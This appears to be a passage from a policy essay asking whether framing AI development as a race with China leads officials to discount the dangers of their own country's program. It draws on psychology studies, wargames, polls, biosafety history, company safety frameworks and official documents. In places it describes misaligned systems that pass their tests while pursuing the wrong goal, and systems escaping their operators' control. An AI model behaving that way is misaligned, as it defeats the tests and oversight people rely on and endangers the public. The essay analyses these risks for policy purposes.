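Related results suggest that the effect of intent on judgments of harm is fairly robust. In *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, participants gave an average harm rating of 4.49 when they read that a person had bad intentions and 2.32 when the intentions were good, compared with 2.99 in a control group. Intent explained about 21% of the variation in ratings that other factors in the analysis did not, a large effect by the standards of psychology. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* reports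 that intent also influenced judges and lawyers, though vivid descriptions of injuries did not. In a review of research on moral judgment, Cushman (2015) describes the tendency to consider intentional harm worse than accidental harm as one of the most reliable findings in the field.

It can be reasonable to judge intended harm as worse than accidental harm. A victim of an attack may suffer distress that the victim of an accident does not, and an attacker may strike again. Enemies also adapt, so a government could be sensible to spend more on defending against them than on preventing accidents. But these reasons don't explain the error about the town's water, since the participants only had to add up numbers.

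An error of the same size about a rival could change leaders' decisions. In the earlier speed example, a leader who gave the rival's catastrophe 79% too much weight would pick a speed of about 0.89 instead of 0.5, raising the true risk from 27.5% to about 32%. That leader would exaggerate the danger from the rival but still count the danger from the home program.

Applying the water shortage findings to an AI program requires several untested assumptions. Ames and Fiske asked about damage that had already happened, while officials must judge the chance of future damage. The participants also had no connection to the person who caused the harm, so the experiments do not show how people judge accidents in their own projects. If either an attack or a misaligned system could kill everyone, people can hardly imagine one result as much bigger than the other. Intent would then have to affect how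 likely each disaster seemed, which these experiments did not measure.

### Dangers people think they control

In a 2002 review, Cynthia Klein and Marie Helweg-Larsen combined the results of earlier studies and found that people who thought they had more control over a danger were more inclined to believe it would strike others rather than themselves. Many people, for example, feel safer driving than sitting beside the driver. Officials might feel safer about their own country's program for a similar reason, since they can inspect it, fund it and order it to stop.

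The best-known experiment on this subject has not held up so well. In 1975 Ellen Langer sold $1 lottery tickets to office workers. Some chose their own ticket, and the seller picked one for the others. When the seller later asked to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen asked for an average of $8.67, compared with $1.96 for the others. Langer called this an illusion of control. But Joowon Klusowski, Deborah Small and Joseph Simmons ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and reported in 2021 that choosing rarely made people think they were more likely to win. When choosing did seem to have that effect, some participants had already believed that certain options were luckier.

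The political scientist Jonathan Renshon applies the idea to war in Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War*, where he lists three causes of leaders' overconfidence, which are the illusion of control, exaggerating one's own strengths, and unrealistic expectations. *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases* describes a wargame in which people from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, first ranked themselves against the other players. The more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Renshon says attempts to cure such biases have had only intermittent success, though people in one negotiation exercise were less overconfident after someone explained the problem to them.

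Officials have more control over a domestic program than over a foreign one, and that control can reduce the danger as well as the worry. With misalignment, however, control can reduce the worry without reducing the danger. The developers of the coin-collecting agent fully controlled its software and still taught it the wrong goal. Somebody in their position could easily feel safer than they were. No experiment described here tested whether officials or engineers make that mistake about AI, so applying the findings on lottery tickets and wargames to misalignment remains a guess.

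### Whether groups correct these errors

Leaders rarely decide alone, and one might hope that advisers would catch a president's mistakes. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne tested this hope in three large experiments. They studied three habits of thought that can push people toward aggressive policies:

- rejecting an offer because an adversary made it
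- assuming that an adversary did harm on purpose
- taking bigger gambles to avoid a loss than to make a gain

Groups showed all three biases about as strongly as individuals did. Groups with a leader did not differ significantly from groups whose members decided as equals. Diverse groups were about as biased as groups of similar people and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Wayne said in Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the work challenges the idea that groups are a "panacea".

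Each of these habits could make a country's own program more dangerous. Officials might dismiss a sensible proposal for joint safety testing because the rival suggested it. They might mistake an accident for an attack if a rival's misaligned system damaged foreign networks. And a leader who believes the country is losing its lead might see a careful pace as a certain loss and a rushed program as a gamble worth taking.

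A 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows how strongly describing a choice in terms of losses can increase risk-taking. They asked students to choose between two programs against a disease that threatened 600 people. When the safer program was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it. When it was described as letting 400 die, which is the same result, 78% preferred a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that everyone would. Talk of falling behind could have a similar effect on decisions about AI, although Kertzer and his colleagues did not study AI and most of their participants had never advised a government.

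Research on actual officials addresses a slightly different question: whether advisers' attitudes to force affect what a country does. Kertzer (2022) presented a study of 2,881 deliberations between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, which also estimated how hawkish 1,073 officials were. Kertzer argues that advisers' attitudes do have an effect, even though presidents have the final say. If so, a safety engineer could also influence decisions, but only if included in the deliberations.

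### The Intelligence Rising games

Some of the most direct evidence about AI comes from a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, a team chooses a few policies and divides its research effort among projects. A team that reaches the most advanced level of AI rolls dice to determine whether its system is safe. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

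No team in those games delayed deploying its most advanced system because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Company teams spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but many then neglected it until the final turns, when they hurried to fund the missing research or tried to get governments to pay for it.

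The result is alarming, but the facilitator had just reminded players of the danger, so it isn't good evidence that they forgot it. They behaved more like the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, which know the risk and take it. The games contain some hints that players' attention narrowed. Government teams often worked on misinformation or autonomous weapons while companies were close to building far more powerful systems, and in some games players turned to other issues after a government acted firmly on safety. But the original rules allowed each team only two policy actions a turn, so the design itself limited how much teams could attend to.

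Other patterns point the opposite way. Players usually worried first about privacy and disinformation, then about catastrophic risks as the systems grew stronger. In almost every game, at least one team championed safety. Some teams paused before reaching the most advanced level, which often prevented a disaster. But no team delayed at the last minute, which is a difficulty for Aschenbrenner's plan because it relies on such a delay.

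The facilitators who drew these lessons had also designed and run the games, and they had written records of only 17 of the 43. No comparison group played without a race, so the games can't show that rivalry caused the behavior. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI or were training to, and five took place at conferences of effective altruists, who are generally very concerned about AI risk. One might expect such players to be too cautious, which makes their refusal to delay more striking, but they may have been acting out how they thought reckless companies would behave. Players also faced no real danger from the risks they took with humanity in the game, and a team that waited on the last turn had no later turn in which to benefit.

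### Surveys about the race with China

Polls suggest that many Americans worry about both China and AI safety. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that public opinion broadly matches the White House's description of a race for dominance. Yet in an April 2026 poll by Change Research, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The firm had found similar views among 2,299 registered voters in March 2025. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll with a compatible result, though a coalition that campaigns for artists' rights paid for it.

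The wording of a poll question can change the answers a great deal. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters in which 57% wanted to ban a local data center built without AI-specific rules, but only 38% wanted a ban when the alternative came with safeguards. A majority supported oversight under all eight wordings, with support ranging from 59% to 78%.

Polls that ask voters to choose between safety and beating China can't show whether talk of a race makes people overlook accidents, because the question itself mentions safety, which a security claim may leave out. Voters also don't receive briefings or have to respond to a rival, so their views are weak evidence of how officials behave under pressure.

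Experiments that vary the message come closer, but these three don't test whether describing AI development as a race changes people's concern about safety. The survey behind GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* randomly assigned Americans different arguments about an arms race with China, then asked about military investment and cooperation, not about accidents in American systems. Zhang and Zu's *International Competition and Technological Preferences* examines how competition affects people's preferences for new technologies, not their concern about safety. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares safety with innovation as reasons for regulation, in areas that include warfare, but a race is not among the features it varies.

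*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a small experiment with 42 people recruited from a chat group linked to LessWrong, a forum where many members discuss AI risk. About half first imagined a crisis in which they were a US president learning of a Chinese AI breakthrough. All of them then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries, and the scenario may have raised those estimates. The sample is far too small and unusual to settle anything, but the result suggests that a frightening story about a rival can make people think about cooperation.

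A better experiment would measure concern about accidents and separate the effect of an enemy from the effect of a deadline. Researchers could tell a random half of the participants that a rival is about to overtake their country in AI, and give a random half of each group only a few minutes to respond. Everyone would then list, unprompted, what could go wrong with their own country's program and estimate how likely each item was. Shorter lists from the rushed participants would suggest that time pressure narrows attention. If those told about the rival listed misalignment as often as the others but rated it less likely, enmity would be leading them to discount the danger rather than omit it.

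## How mandates, secrecy and baselines leave out the home program

Even officials free of the biases that psychologists describe could overlook the dangers of their own program because of how governments divide work and information. In the earlier worked example, a country that chose the best speed faced a 15% chance of catastrophe from the rival and a 12.5% chance from its home program. Suppose its leader asks how much danger AI poses. The intelligence agency, which studies foreign programs, correctly answers 15%. Engineers at the national laboratory correctly report a 12.5% danger from their own system to the laboratory's director. If it is nobody's job to add the two figures, the leader hears 15% when the true total is 27.5%.

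The laboratory's figure can also be wrong before anyone tries to add it to a total. Secrecy may keep out a specialist who would have corrected it, or the director may compare the laboratory with the rival and report that the laboratory adds no danger.

### The mandate of the intelligence agencies

In March 2026 the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), which includes the CIA and the National Security Agency, published its *Annual Threat Assessment*. The U.S. Code requires the Director of National Intelligence to send Congress a yearly report on "worldwide threats to the national security of the United States". The director may classify only an annex, to protect intelligence sources and methods, and congressional committees can question the director about the report in open session.

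That wording doesn't limit the report to foreign actors. The United States is part of the world, and an AI system built in California could threaten the country's security. The preceding section of the Code requires a national intelligence strategy that covers both insider threats to the agencies and sources of institutional and technological risk. Congress has therefore asked the agencies to examine internal risks before, though apparently these were risks to their own work.

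The agencies say their 2026 assessment covers the most direct and serious threats to the United States, mainly over the next year. It includes some dangers that arise at home. For example, the agencies think the most likely terrorist attack would come from a lone offender who already lives in the United States but is inspired by foreign groups.

Their section on AI takes up about a page. They warn that other powers' progress is challenging American economic competitiveness and national security advantages. They call China the most capable competitor and say it aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. They also write that humans must keep control of "the machines", and that military and intelligence uses need careful engineering before broad deployment because they carry risks, including from AI autonomy.

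The agencies do mention loss of control in those two sentences, but they don't estimate how likely it is or describe how it might happen, and on the AI pages they don't name a failure of any American system. They never call the risk small, so they haven't discounted it, but they also give no analysis that would count as accepting it. A president who read those pages would learn what China wants and by when, but nothing that would help weigh China's progress against a fault in an American model.

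Elsewhere in the assessment, the agencies do describe American programs as a source of danger when a foreign government reacts to them. They expect improvements to American satellites to pose a security dilemma for competitors, who will probably seek new weapons in response. They also think Chinese officials fear that Golden Dome, the planned American missile defense, would make the United States more willing to attack in a crisis. They come closer to describing self-inflicted risk when they mention that advances in biotechnology could lead to an accidental release of pathogens, but that passage is mostly about foreign weapons programs.

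There are good reasons for this focus. Intelligence agencies are good at finding out what foreign governments hide, but a CIA analyst has no special insight into how an American company trains its models. Many people would also object to spies investigating domestic companies, and the 1947 law that created the CIA denied it any internal security functions. Slower dangers naturally fall outside a one-year horizon. Other offices may have studied misalignment thoroughly in their own documents.

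The division of work becomes a problem if no other office has an equally strong duty to assess the home program. That job then falls to the office that runs the program, which knows the most about it but also has the most to lose from bad news. The office may also be under orders to hurry, and the Pentagon has set up a board to remove barriers to its AI projects. Even if engineers write an honest and excellent risk analysis, it might never get past a director whose career depends on the schedule.

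The person who decides how fast to go may therefore know less about the home program than about the rival's, because an annual report to Congress covers the danger from the rival, while information about the danger from the home program is passed on only if someone chooses to do so.

### How secrecy keeps out specialists

An office with a clear duty to study hazards at home may still miss them if the program that creates them is secret. Governments often divide secret work into compartments so that each person sees only what their job requires. This limits how much a spy can steal, but it also means fewer people can notice a mistake.

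Suppose the national laboratory builds a targeting system with a hidden fault like the coin-collecting agent's. A university researcher who remembered that experiment might suggest the right test within minutes, but has no clearance to see how the laboratory trained the system. The laboratory's staff have clearance, but they are weapons engineers who have never heard of the experiment. Their tests all miss the fault, and they send the director an honest estimate of the risk that is much too low.

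An exemption from review can have the same effect. If parliament lets the laboratory skip its safety review, the outside reviewers never see the system.

Some secrecy is still sensible, since a rival could copy an advanced system or exploit its flaws. A government can reduce the conflict between secrecy and outside review by giving a few outside specialists clearance, but it has to choose them before anyone knows what the hazard is or what expertise it requires.

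Public evidence about secret AI programs is thin. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that corporate secrecy shields the developers of military AI while classification shields its use. They argue that this worsens the lack of independent scrutiny, but they mention it only briefly and give no example of a hazard missed because of secrecy. American biodefense is a better-documented case of officials losing track of danger at home, although secrecy was only part of the explanation.

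### The anthrax letters and the laboratories that followed

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and to news organizations. The notes inside carried the date of the September 11 attacks and the words "Death to America". According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the letters killed five people and sickened 17 others. Another 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and one contaminated mail center did not reopen until 2005.

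The notes in the anthrax letters suggested foreign terrorists. Investigators did not know at first whether a foreign state, a terrorist group or someone in the United States had sent them. They later concluded that the spores came from a batch at the US Army's biodefense laboratory, and that Bruce Ivins, the scientist who had made and kept the batch, mailed the letters alone. Because the field was so specialized, the people best able to help find the culprit were also the most likely suspects. Ivins himself, for example, had supplied samples to the FBI's collection of anthrax strains.

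Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the case against him. In 2011 a National Research Council committee reviewed the laboratory work. It agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain of anthrax. But it found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). Good Morning America reported two of the reasons: somebody would have had to grow more spores from the batch in Ivins's flask to produce those in the letters, and the data did not rule out other sources.

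The committee did not clear Ivins. The Associated Press (2011) quoted one member as saying the evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated". The Justice Department also relied on evidence outside the committee's review, such as Ivins's unusual hours in the laboratory just before each mailing. The department's conclusion is probably the best available explanation, but it has not been proven.

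If the department is right, an attack that looked foreign came from inside a program meant to protect the country. It was a deliberate crime, so it resembles sabotage more than misalignment, but it shows that a defensive program can be a source of the danger it exists to prevent.

The government responded partly by building more laboratories of the same general kind. High-containment laboratories handle germs that can spread through the air and kill people. Their number began to grow in the 1990s and grew faster after the letters, according to *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The new laboratories had useful work to do, including developing vaccines and treatments, but each one also gave more people access to dangerous germs and created another place from which the germs could escape.

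In an earlier report, *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), GAO found that no federal agency was tracking the expansion or its combined risk. GAO restated the finding in later testimony, also titled *High-Containment Laboratories*, saying that no federal agency knew how many of these laboratories existed in the United States or what risk they posed together. The 2013 report described a similar gap in planning, because no single agency was responsible for assessing how many laboratories the country needed.

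If each laboratory has a 0.1% chance per year of a serious leak, and leaks at different laboratories are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 1% with 10 laboratories and about 9.5% with 100. During an expansion from 10 to 100, every laboratory's safety officer could correctly report a risk of 0.1% while the combined risk to the public rose almost tenfold.

The 2009 finding may be out of date. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) describes several layers of American rules. The main safety manual, which is only advisory, recommends that institutions assess a project's risks before it begins, and binding regulations cover the most dangerous germs. These rules can make each laboratory safer, but somebody still has to add up the risks from all laboratories to know the national total.

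The gap that GAO found arose because the laboratories belonged to or served different agencies, none of which had the duty to count them all. Secrecy does not explain it. A government could therefore declassify every document about its AI projects and still not know their combined risk, though secrecy would make the counting harder.

### Counting only the added risk

Safety officers often report marginal risk, which is how much a system changes the risk compared with some baseline, such as a world in which the system doesn't exist. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the research center GovAI, consider this generally sensible. Nobody has good data on how often an AI system causes a catastrophe, so comparing the danger of two systems is easier than estimating the danger of either one.

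A comparison can mislead when the baseline is a rival's system. The national laboratory's 12.5% risk is lower than the rival's 15%, so the laboratory's director could truthfully report that the home program is safer. A leader who concluded from this that the home program added no risk would again count only the rival's 15%.

A larger invented example shows how this can happen across an industry. Five companies each have a powerful AI system. A system with strong safeguards has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one with weak safeguards has a 4% chance. One company uses weak safeguards from the start. The other four compare themselves with it, see that the world already contains a 4% system, and decide that they may as well weaken theirs too. The effect depends on what kind of catastrophe they are trying to prevent:

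| Type of catastrophe | Total risk with one weakly guarded system | Total risk with five |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses whichever system has the weakest safeguards | 4% | 4% |
| Any system could escape its operators' control, independently of the others | 7.8% | 18.5% |

In the first row, the companies are right. The terrorist would have used the careless company's system anyway, so the other four gained nothing from their safeguards. In the second row, total risk more than doubles, yet each company can truthfully report that its system is no more dangerous than one already in use.

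A careful company would instead ask how much its own decision changes the total. The first of the four to weaken its safeguards would find that the total rises from 7.8% to about 10.6%. This method is better because it reveals an increase that the comparison between systems hides. But if each later company starts from the new total, it too reports an increase of less than three points, even though the four increases together add almost 11.

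Williams and colleagues call this gradual accumulation a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster version, in which one company abandons a safeguard and the others quickly follow to avoid losing customers.

One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an association of AI companies, contrasts marginal risk with standards set at a particular point in time. If the five companies measured the total against a year before any of their systems existed, the last one would have to report 18.5%. But a fixed baseline could prevent a careful company from releasing a system that added almost no risk, because others had already used up all the risk the standard allowed.

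Biologists sometimes use a moving baseline too. According to Williams and colleagues, if several laboratories already work on a virus, one more may seem to add fairly little risk. They add that biologists work under much stricter oversight than AI companies. Even so, repeated decisions like this could have produced the growth in combined risk that nobody was tracking in 2009.

### Clauses in company safety frameworks

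AI companies make the same kind of comparison in their safety frameworks, which set out when a model needs stronger safeguards. Thirteen organizations had published a framework by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

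Anthropic's May 2025 framework allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that the increase in risk "attributable to us would be small". It also promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation. Its first framework, in 2023, had allowed something similar only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the authorities.

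OpenAI added its clause in April 2025 and attached more conditions. Before weakening its safeguards, the company must rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a dangerous system without comparable ones, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's. Google DeepMind said in its September 2025 version that it might adjust its security levels if a model was no more capable than public models with weaker security.

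The other clauses are less direct. Meta set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning one that would not happen without that model. Microsoft and Amazon wrote that they consider how much a model adds to tools already available, which could include competitors' models.

Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. The median company scored only 17% for its commitments on analyzing and evaluating risk, and a company that matched the best competitor on every point would have scored 39%. These low scores are a concern for clauses that depend on comparing risks accurately.

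The case for the clauses is strongest for misuse, as in the table's first row. Safeguards take time and money, and a company that keeps them when they make nobody safer may lose customers to a careless competitor. If those customers move to the more dangerous system, the careful company's strict safeguards could even increase the risk. OpenAI's conditions also address part of the objection, because a company that honestly judges the *overall* risk would notice the rise from 7.8% to 10.6% and have to decide whether it was meaningful.

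Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make this judgment reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution because it had not yet determined whether its own model had crossed the relevant threshold. Judging a competitor's model would be harder, and competitors may not reveal all their safeguards. A company that wanted to move faster might also have an incentive to underestimate those safeguards.

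Even for misuse, the argument assumes that criminals know which system is easiest to abuse and can switch to it without trouble. They might instead use the famous model they already know. They could also combine two models with different strengths to do something neither could do alone.

The argument is weakest for accidents and loss of control. An AI model that gives dangerous medical advice harms more people as more people use it, whatever other companies' models do. Williams and colleagues note that if one model has a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, a second such model could double that chance. Escaped systems might also make each other more dangerous, in which case the 18.5% in the table would be too low.

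They compare the companies' reasoning to an asbestos case. A worker spends time in five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway because the other owners provided no protection. Some courts would still hold every owner liable. The lack of protection at other mines would be a poor defense for an owner who had no protective equipment, but that owner would also have a real reason to want a law that bound all five, much as Anthropic promised to ask for regulation.

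Comparisons with others can also raise standards. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones. The company clauses can instead lower standards, because the least careful developer can trigger them.

A government in a race could apply the same reasoning to a whole country. If a rival is about to build an unsafe system, the government could argue that the danger already exists and that skipping its own safety review adds little to it. That might hold for misuse by terrorists who could obtain either system. It fails for misalignment, because the government's own system could cause a separate disaster, and the government would be wrongly counting that risk as part of the danger from the rival.

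### Military safety standards in an arms race

Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, argue that talk of a race is lowering safety thresholds in the military too. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. During the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered comparable to the risks of ordinary life. He based the figure on the risks the public accepted, not on how dangerous Soviet reactors were.

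Safety engineers still use fixed limits. At the strictest of four common levels, a protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. At the loosest, it may fail up to once in ten. A manufacturer can't justify moving to a looser level by showing that a competitor's equipment fails more often.

Khlaaf and West believe that AI developers and AI safety organizations are using the race with China and what the two call speculative existential risks to justify abandoning this approach. They accuse developers of borrowing terms such as "safety case" while dropping what the terms require. In traditional engineering, a safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use. Developers instead test a model's general abilities, which does little to show whether it can safely identify targets in a war. Khlaaf and West also object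 that developers are deciding how much risk is tolerable, when engineers should measure the risk and democratic institutions should set the limit.

Khlaaf and West end by warning that a military that adopts poorly tested AI gives its enemies new vulnerabilities to attack, so cutting safety to stay ahead of China could leave the United States weaker. They cite the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, who said that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations. They also point to a Pentagon task force on generative AI that ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experimentation. They fear that civilian services such as the police and power companies could later copy the military's lower standards.

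This is a useful reply to the claim that a country in an arms race can't keep fixed safety limits. But the nuclear precedent is mixed, because Starr's figure was for civilian power stations. American plants that made plutonium for bombs, such as Hanford in Washington State, released radioactive waste into their surroundings for decades. Khlaaf and West also rely more on what developers and officials have said than on measurements of failure rates before and after standards changed. They make a plausible case that the race is lowering military thresholds, but they don't show by how much.

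They are also skeptical of alignment research, which they think confuses a system's intentions with its safety. But their own definition of unsafe includes harm caused by a system's intentions, so it would cover a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets. A fixed limit on failures could therefore cover some kinds of misalignment without using the word. Setting a limit for loss of control would be much harder. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times and calculate its failure rate, but they have no comparable record of AI systems escaping human control.

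## What official AI documents include and omit

Official documents on AI can be used to test whether naming an enemy leads officials to overlook the dangers of their own country's program. Two pairs of researchers have compared the wording of such documents, and both found clear differences. But finding out whether officials omitted, discounted or accepted the danger of misalignment requires reading the documents, because word counts can't show it.

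### The language of threat and the language of risk

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 statements about AI in the United States. Some came from government departments and advisory bodies, and others from scientists and independent experts, including Aschenbrenner. The researchers chose CNN and *The New York Times* to represent the press.

The researchers used 30 labels, such as "adversary", "militarization" and "regulation". They took the first labels from securitization theory and added others after an initial round of reading. They marked the passages each label fitted, then counted the marks and how often two labels occurred together. "Regulation" occurred with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" only 7 times. This pattern fits Corry's account of risk-based reasoning.

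The sharpest contrast they report is between two official documents. One is President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. The other is a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress created in 2018. The figures are each label's share of all the labels in the document:

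| Label | 2023 executive order | Commission report |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also counted 696 references to China in the commission's report. They think each body's job helps explain the difference, which is probably right. Congress told the commission to find ways to advance AI to meet the country's "national security and defense needs", so its members would have written about the military even if China had no AI program. A 2020 report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for lawmakers of both parties, scored 43.7% for "militarization". The order also came almost a year after the release of ChatGPT, when many more people were worried about AI.

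The study's labels don't distinguish domestic dangers from foreign ones. A passage about a faulty American system and one about a Chinese cyberattack could both be labeled "risk". The study therefore supports the claim that officials use two kinds of language about AI, but it doesn't test whether either kind leads them to overlook dangers from their own country's program.

### Which commission report they coded

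Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count 696 references to China in a report they cite as NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019), but they probably coded NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021). The interim report has 96 pages, so 696 references would average more than seven a page, yet its first 18 pages contain only about 14. The final report has 751 pages, so the average would be a little under one a page.

The mix-up affects one of their suggestions. They noticed that most of the threat-based documents came from Trump's first term and more of the risk-based ones from Biden's, though they call this evidence inconclusive. The commission, which had members from both parties, published its final report in March 2021, after Biden took office. Their main example of threat language is therefore poor evidence about either president's outlook.

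The interim report is full of threat language, but it also includes hazards that could arise at home, which a count can miss. The commissioners wrote that AI could endanger the United States through what an adversary does with it and through what a system without safeguards could do "irrespective of who wields the technology". The last of the eight dangers they listed is accidents. They warned that some countries might adopt AI before it was ready, and that interactions between AI systems could have catastrophic results.

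When the commissioners described AI that people rush into use without enough testing, they told readers to look at what America's competitors had already done. Any country could create this hazard, but the examples in that passage came only from China and Russia.

### What "safety" means in three sets of laws

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official AI policies from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They moved a window 15 words wide along each text and recorded which words appeared in it together. They then scored each pair of words by how much more often the two met than chance would predict. If p(x) is the share of windows that contain word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y, the score is usually:

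NPMI = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

A score of 0 means that the two words appear together exactly as often as they would by chance, and a score of 1 means that they always appear together. Suppose "safety" is in 10% of the windows, "health" is in 5% and both are in 2%. By chance, both would be in 0.5%, so the words appear together four times as often as expected and score about 0.35.

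| Official texts | Words most closely tied to "safety" |
|---|---|
| European Union | health (0.52), security (0.32), trustworthy AI (0.27) |
| United States | robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34), risk mitigation (0.23) |
| China | stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23), rights and interests (0.23) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same word for different things. In their reading, European officials treat AI as a product to certify, American officials treat it as a system to make reliable, and Chinese officials treat it as a service that must not disturb social order. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, which makes the last two meanings hard to distinguish. Guo and Zhang argue that geopolitical rivalry alone can't explain these differences, because each government fits AI into the kind of administration it already has.

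Their American result is based on very little text. If the window moves one word at a time, a word that occurs once falls in 15 windows. They give a count of 15 for both "robustness" and "reliability", so each word seems to occur only once in their American material. Their scores also imply only about 2,000 windows for the United States, compared with about 7,400 for the EU and 6,200 for China. That suggests an American sample of about 2,000 words after cleaning, far less than the 2023 order alone should have supplied. The European link between safety and health is much better supported, since "health" seems to occur about 65 times.

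### What counting words misses

A keyword search for "alignment" in the Trump administration's 2025 plan for AI would find a passage about testing Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points", which has nothing to do with misalignment. "Control" is just as ambiguous, because it can refer to exports, weapons or an AI system that has escaped its operators.

The number of mentions is also a poor measure of importance. Officials could ignore ten pages they wrote on a hazard, or set a department's priorities in one sentence. Guo and Zhang acknowledge another limit of policy texts, which describe how governing should work and may differ from what officials do in practice.

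### The 2025 AI Action Plan

Three officials, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio in his role as national security adviser, signed the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). They write that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and must win it. Near the end they say that the government must prevent malicious actors from misusing or stealing advanced technology, and must "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". Misuse and theft require someone who intends harm, so misalignment would have to count among the "emerging and unforeseen" risks, although researchers had been describing it for years.

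Officials go further in the body of the plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). They admit that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are "poorly understood" and that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. They propose a research program on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on ways to control AI systems, and they want emergency plans to cover AI failures.

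The officials included the hazard of unpredictable AI. They study it because unpredictability makes AI hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of the commission's final report, argues similarly that leaders won't adopt systems that behave unpredictably and Congress won't fund them.

Treating the hazard as an obstacle to adoption works well for ordinary unreliability, because when a system keeps failing, users complain until someone fixes it. But a misaligned system may give users nothing to complain about. Like the coin-collecting agent, a misaligned military system could pass its tests, win its users' trust and spread widely before conditions changed. The plan does not estimate how likely this is or how much damage it could do, so it does not amount to accepting the risk in the strict sense either.

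The White House AI Action Plan's section on the most powerful models is more about misuse. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed its statement that such models "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", with cyberattacks among the examples. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is central to evaluating these risks. In March 2026, CNAS was still recommending that the Commerce Department center add alignment to its focus areas.

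Under the plan, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies should also regularly compare how far the United States and its rivals have adopted AI. A country could come out ahead in that comparison by deploying unsafe systems faster than anyone else.

### The Pentagon memo of January 2026

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth sent senior military leaders a six-page AI strategy memo. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but did not estimate either risk or describe what imperfect alignment might lead to.

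He doesn't define alignment either. CNAS takes the sentence to be about AI systems, and points out that the Pentagon's AI office elsewhere defines alignment as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values. That is broader than whether a system pursues its intended objective. Because the memo is about cutting bureaucracy, the phrase could also mean imperfect agreement among offices, though this seems less likely. In that case, the memo would omit AI misalignment altogether.

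Even a correct ranking of the risks wouldn't determine how fast to go. In the earlier example, the rival was still the larger danger at the best speed, but going any faster would have raised the total risk. To justify going faster, Hegseth would have needed to compare how much each risk changes with speed.

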